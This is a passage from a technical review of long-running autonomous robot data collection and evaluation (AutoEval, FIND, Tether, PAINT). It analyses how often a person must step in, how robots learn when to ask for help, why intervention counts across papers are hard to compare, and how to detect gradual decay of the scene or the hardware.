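If each reset failed 5% of the time and the failures were independent, three would fail in a row only once in 8,000 trials, but AutoEval needed a person about once in 283. Repeating the same motion probably fixes most near misses, but it can't retrieve an object that has left the workspace or pick up an arm that has collapsed on the table. Better resets may therefore not much reduce how often a person has to step in.

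Zhou and colleagues estimate that each of the three interventions in the 24-hour run took one minute of a person's time, while running the same trials by hand would take a person about 16 hours. The robot loses much more time waiting for someone to respond. Zhou and colleagues assume a response time of 30 minutes during the day and 8 hours at night, with interventions spread randomly over the 24 hours, and estimate that about 19 hours of useful running time would remain.

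This estimate fits an average wait of four hours at night, which is what would happen if the robot got stuck at a random moment in an 8-hour night and someone arrived at the end of it. On average, one of the three interventions would fall at night and follow a four-hour wait, and the other two would each follow a half-hour wait, for a total of five hours. If the robot waited eight hours after every night-time failure, only 15 useful hours would remain. Even with the four-hour average, the robot would wait about 100 times as long as the person would spend helping it.

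The count also leaves out the time someone might spend checking the results. In the eggplant test described earlier, failed resets led to three false successes in 50 trials. Zhou and colleagues say a person can check 50 trials and remove such errors in one or two minutes. At that rate, checking 850 episodes would take 17 to 34 minutes, much longer than the interventions.

### Learning when to ask

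AutoEval's rule of about three failed resets is easy to apply, but it requires a reset policy, and FIND and Tether have none. A robot could instead learn to recognise the scenes it can't recover from. Xie and colleagues developed a method for this, PAINT, which uses the definition of irreversible states given earlier.

A classifier estimates the probability that the robot's current state is reversible. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot asks for help. The person resets the scene and labels the states recorded since the last intervention, using the halving method described earlier to find the moment when recovery became impossible. The classifier then learns from these labels.

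The labels also teach the robot to avoid getting stuck. Whenever an action leads to an irreversible state, the software replaces the normal reward with a penalty $p$ that is lower than any reward the task can give. The robot would receive this penalty at every later step too, so the total value of the action is

$$p + \gamma p + \gamma^2 p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With $p=-1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total is −100. The software can assign this value directly, so the robot does not have to spend hours in a hopeless scene to learn how bad it is.

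In simulated object-handling tasks, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in three million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. At the 15 steps per second of Tether's robot, that would be one intervention about every 33 minutes. This is a good result for a robot that is still learning its task, but it would not allow the robot to run unattended overnight.

Much of the improvement comes from changing when the robot requests help. In Leave No Trace, the method with the early abort, the robot requests a hard reset when it has failed to return to its starting scene, even though it may still be able to continue from where it is. In PAINT, the robot requests help only when the state looks irreversible, and Xie and colleagues found that this required significantly fewer interventions.

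They also prove that if the classifier's estimate of reversibility is never off by more than $\delta$, the policy's loss in total reward is at most proportional to $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, so a more accurate classifier tightens the limit on this loss. The guarantee is weak in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a robot can collect at most 100, but an error of 0.01 already allows a loss of about 200.

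A bigger practical problem, which Leave No Trace shares, is that the robot must get stuck before it can learn to recognise such states, so it may not report the first bowl that lands upside down. A real system could start with a simpler rule, such as asking for help after three failed attempts to grasp the same object, and use the resulting labels to train a classifier.

The best threshold also depends on who can respond. During the day, an unnecessary call takes a minute of someone's time, so the robot should call early. At night, the call may wake someone or go unseen until morning, so the robot should send the message and continue with any tasks that are still feasible and safe, although AutoEval's drawer test has no other object to switch to.

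### Why the runs are hard to compare

The papers are hard to compare mainly because they count different events. *Habilis-β* counts an intervention whenever the robot fails to finish a task cycle within the time limit. In the real world, its robot completed 124 tasks in an hour with a success rate of 82.7%, which implies about 26 failures, the same as the number of interventions.

By that standard, each of Tether's 861 failed attempts might count as an intervention. Its mean time between interventions would then drop from 5.2 hours to about 109 seconds, shorter than that of Habilis-β. The stricter rule suits a warehouse, where an unfinished task delays the work, but it suits data collection less well, because a failed attempt is often still useful and the robot can usually continue.

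How long a VLA called π0.5 runs between interventions depends on the setup. The Habilis-β tests used it as a comparison, and it lasted 46 seconds. In FIND, the same base model lasted 12 minutes, with separate training and a small network to correct its movements. The tasks and robots also differed, so the counting rule explains only part of the gap. PlayWorld also uses π0.5 but has no intervention count.

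The ranking can also depend on whether interventions are counted per episode or per hour. Tether needed help in 0.26% of episodes and AutoEval in 0.35%. But AutoEval needed help less often per hour, because its episodes took about 102 seconds each, including the reset, compared with 48 seconds for Tether. A slow robot can go longer without help because it attempts less, so a fair report needs both rates.

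AutoEval's 24-hour run is also weaker evidence about accumulated change than its length suggests. Its reset policy restores the scene after every trial, and tape holds the drawer to the table, so objects had little opportunity to drift or pile up. The run is a good test of the resets and the hardware, but FIND and Tether tested accumulated change more directly.

In FIND, the policy also changed during the run. It improved with practice, which should have reduced interventions, but the software kept choosing the tasks at which the policy was weakest, which should have increased them. The intervention rate could therefore have stayed steady even as the scene got worse.

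People in the room can also affect the intervention count. A person who needs to help every 12 minutes is presumably nearby and, unlike someone at home, may step in when the robot could still have recovered by itself. In PlayWorld, people can add and remove objects during collection, which may refresh the scene without a recorded intervention.

Finally, a low count can come from a robot that does nothing useful, like the one that folded a cloth all night. Xie and colleagues use a measure that would expose this. They add up the robot's remaining shortfall after each intervention:

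$$\sum_k \bigl(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the expected reward of the best policy, and $J(\pi_k)$ is that of the policy the robot has learned after $k$ interventions. A robot that learns a lot between interventions has a low total. For data collection, a simpler measure would be the number of useful recordings per intervention, counted separately for each task. Tether produced 217 successes per intervention, and every task had at least 141 successes in total, so its low intervention count did not come from repeating one easy task.

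### How to measure cumulative decay

None of the intervention counts shows whether runs get worse with time, which matters most for runs longer than those already tried. If Tether's intervention rate started at zero in each 6.5-hour session and rose steadily, with the same overall average, the chance of an 8-hour night without an intervention would be 15%, compared with 21% at a constant rate. For 12 hours, it would be 1.4% instead of 10%.

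The most direct check is to record when each intervention happens and compare the rates by hour, but this requires many interventions. In FIND's run, at least 21 of the 30 interventions would have had to fall in the second half for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Tether's run had only five, so no split would be significant. Even if the rate were constant, all five would fall in the same half about 6% of the time.

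Researchers would need about 70 interventions to have an 80% chance of detecting an intervention rate that doubles between the first and second halves. Collecting that many would take over 360 hours at Tether's rate and 14 hours at FIND's. If FIND's other four runs were like the published one, the five together contain about 150 interventions, so Fang and colleagues may already have enough data to detect such a change.

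Each intervention partly restores the scene, so researchers should consider the time since a person last touched the table as well as the time since the run began. If damage to the scene accumulates, the risk that a person must step in should rise during each undisturbed stretch and drop after each correction, whereas if the arm is overheating, the risk should keep rising until the arm rests, even if someone tidies the table.

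Tracking **the number of feasible tasks** could expose a problem before anyone needs to intervene. FIND computes the feasible set $F(z_k)$ before every episode, so recording its size would take almost no extra work. In an ordinary scene, about four of the eight tasks are feasible, one from each pair. If two cubes jam together, the count drops to two.

This count can also vary for harmless reasons. In Tether, an ordinary scene allows between one and three tasks, depending on where the toy and the bowl are. The number of different tasks the robot has been able to start in the last 100 episodes would be a steadier measure. On this measure, the cloth-folding robot would soon show a sharp drop, even though it always had at least one task it could start.

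**The distance of objects from their starting positions** would show drift more directly. Zhou and colleagues did a similar check for AutoEval, plotting the eggplant's starting position in three runs of 50 trials each. The positions covered about the same area in all three, so the reset policy was not gradually moving the eggplant to one side.

Without resets, objects are supposed to move around, so their average distance from their starting points will rise at first even in a healthy run, but it should then level off. If each episode moves a toy 1 cm in a random direction, the toy will typically be about 10 cm from its starting point after 100 episodes. If every push goes the same way, it would travel 100 cm and leave the arm's reach well before the last episode. Plotting each object separately would reveal a lost toy that the average could hide.

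Positions do not show whether a mitt has softened or a motor has become hot. A fixed test at regular intervals could detect both. AutoEval's repeated blocks of drawer trials revealed the overheating, and a comparison of results two months apart showed no change greater than 3 successes out of 50. During a collection run, the robot could stop every two hours and attempt the same task 20 times from the same starting position. With so few attempts, only a large change would stand out, such as a drop in success rate from 80% to 55%.

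Running a test with a rigid object alongside one with the mitt would help to tell a softened mitt from a hot motor, because the first would mainly measure the robot and the second would measure the robot and the mitt together.
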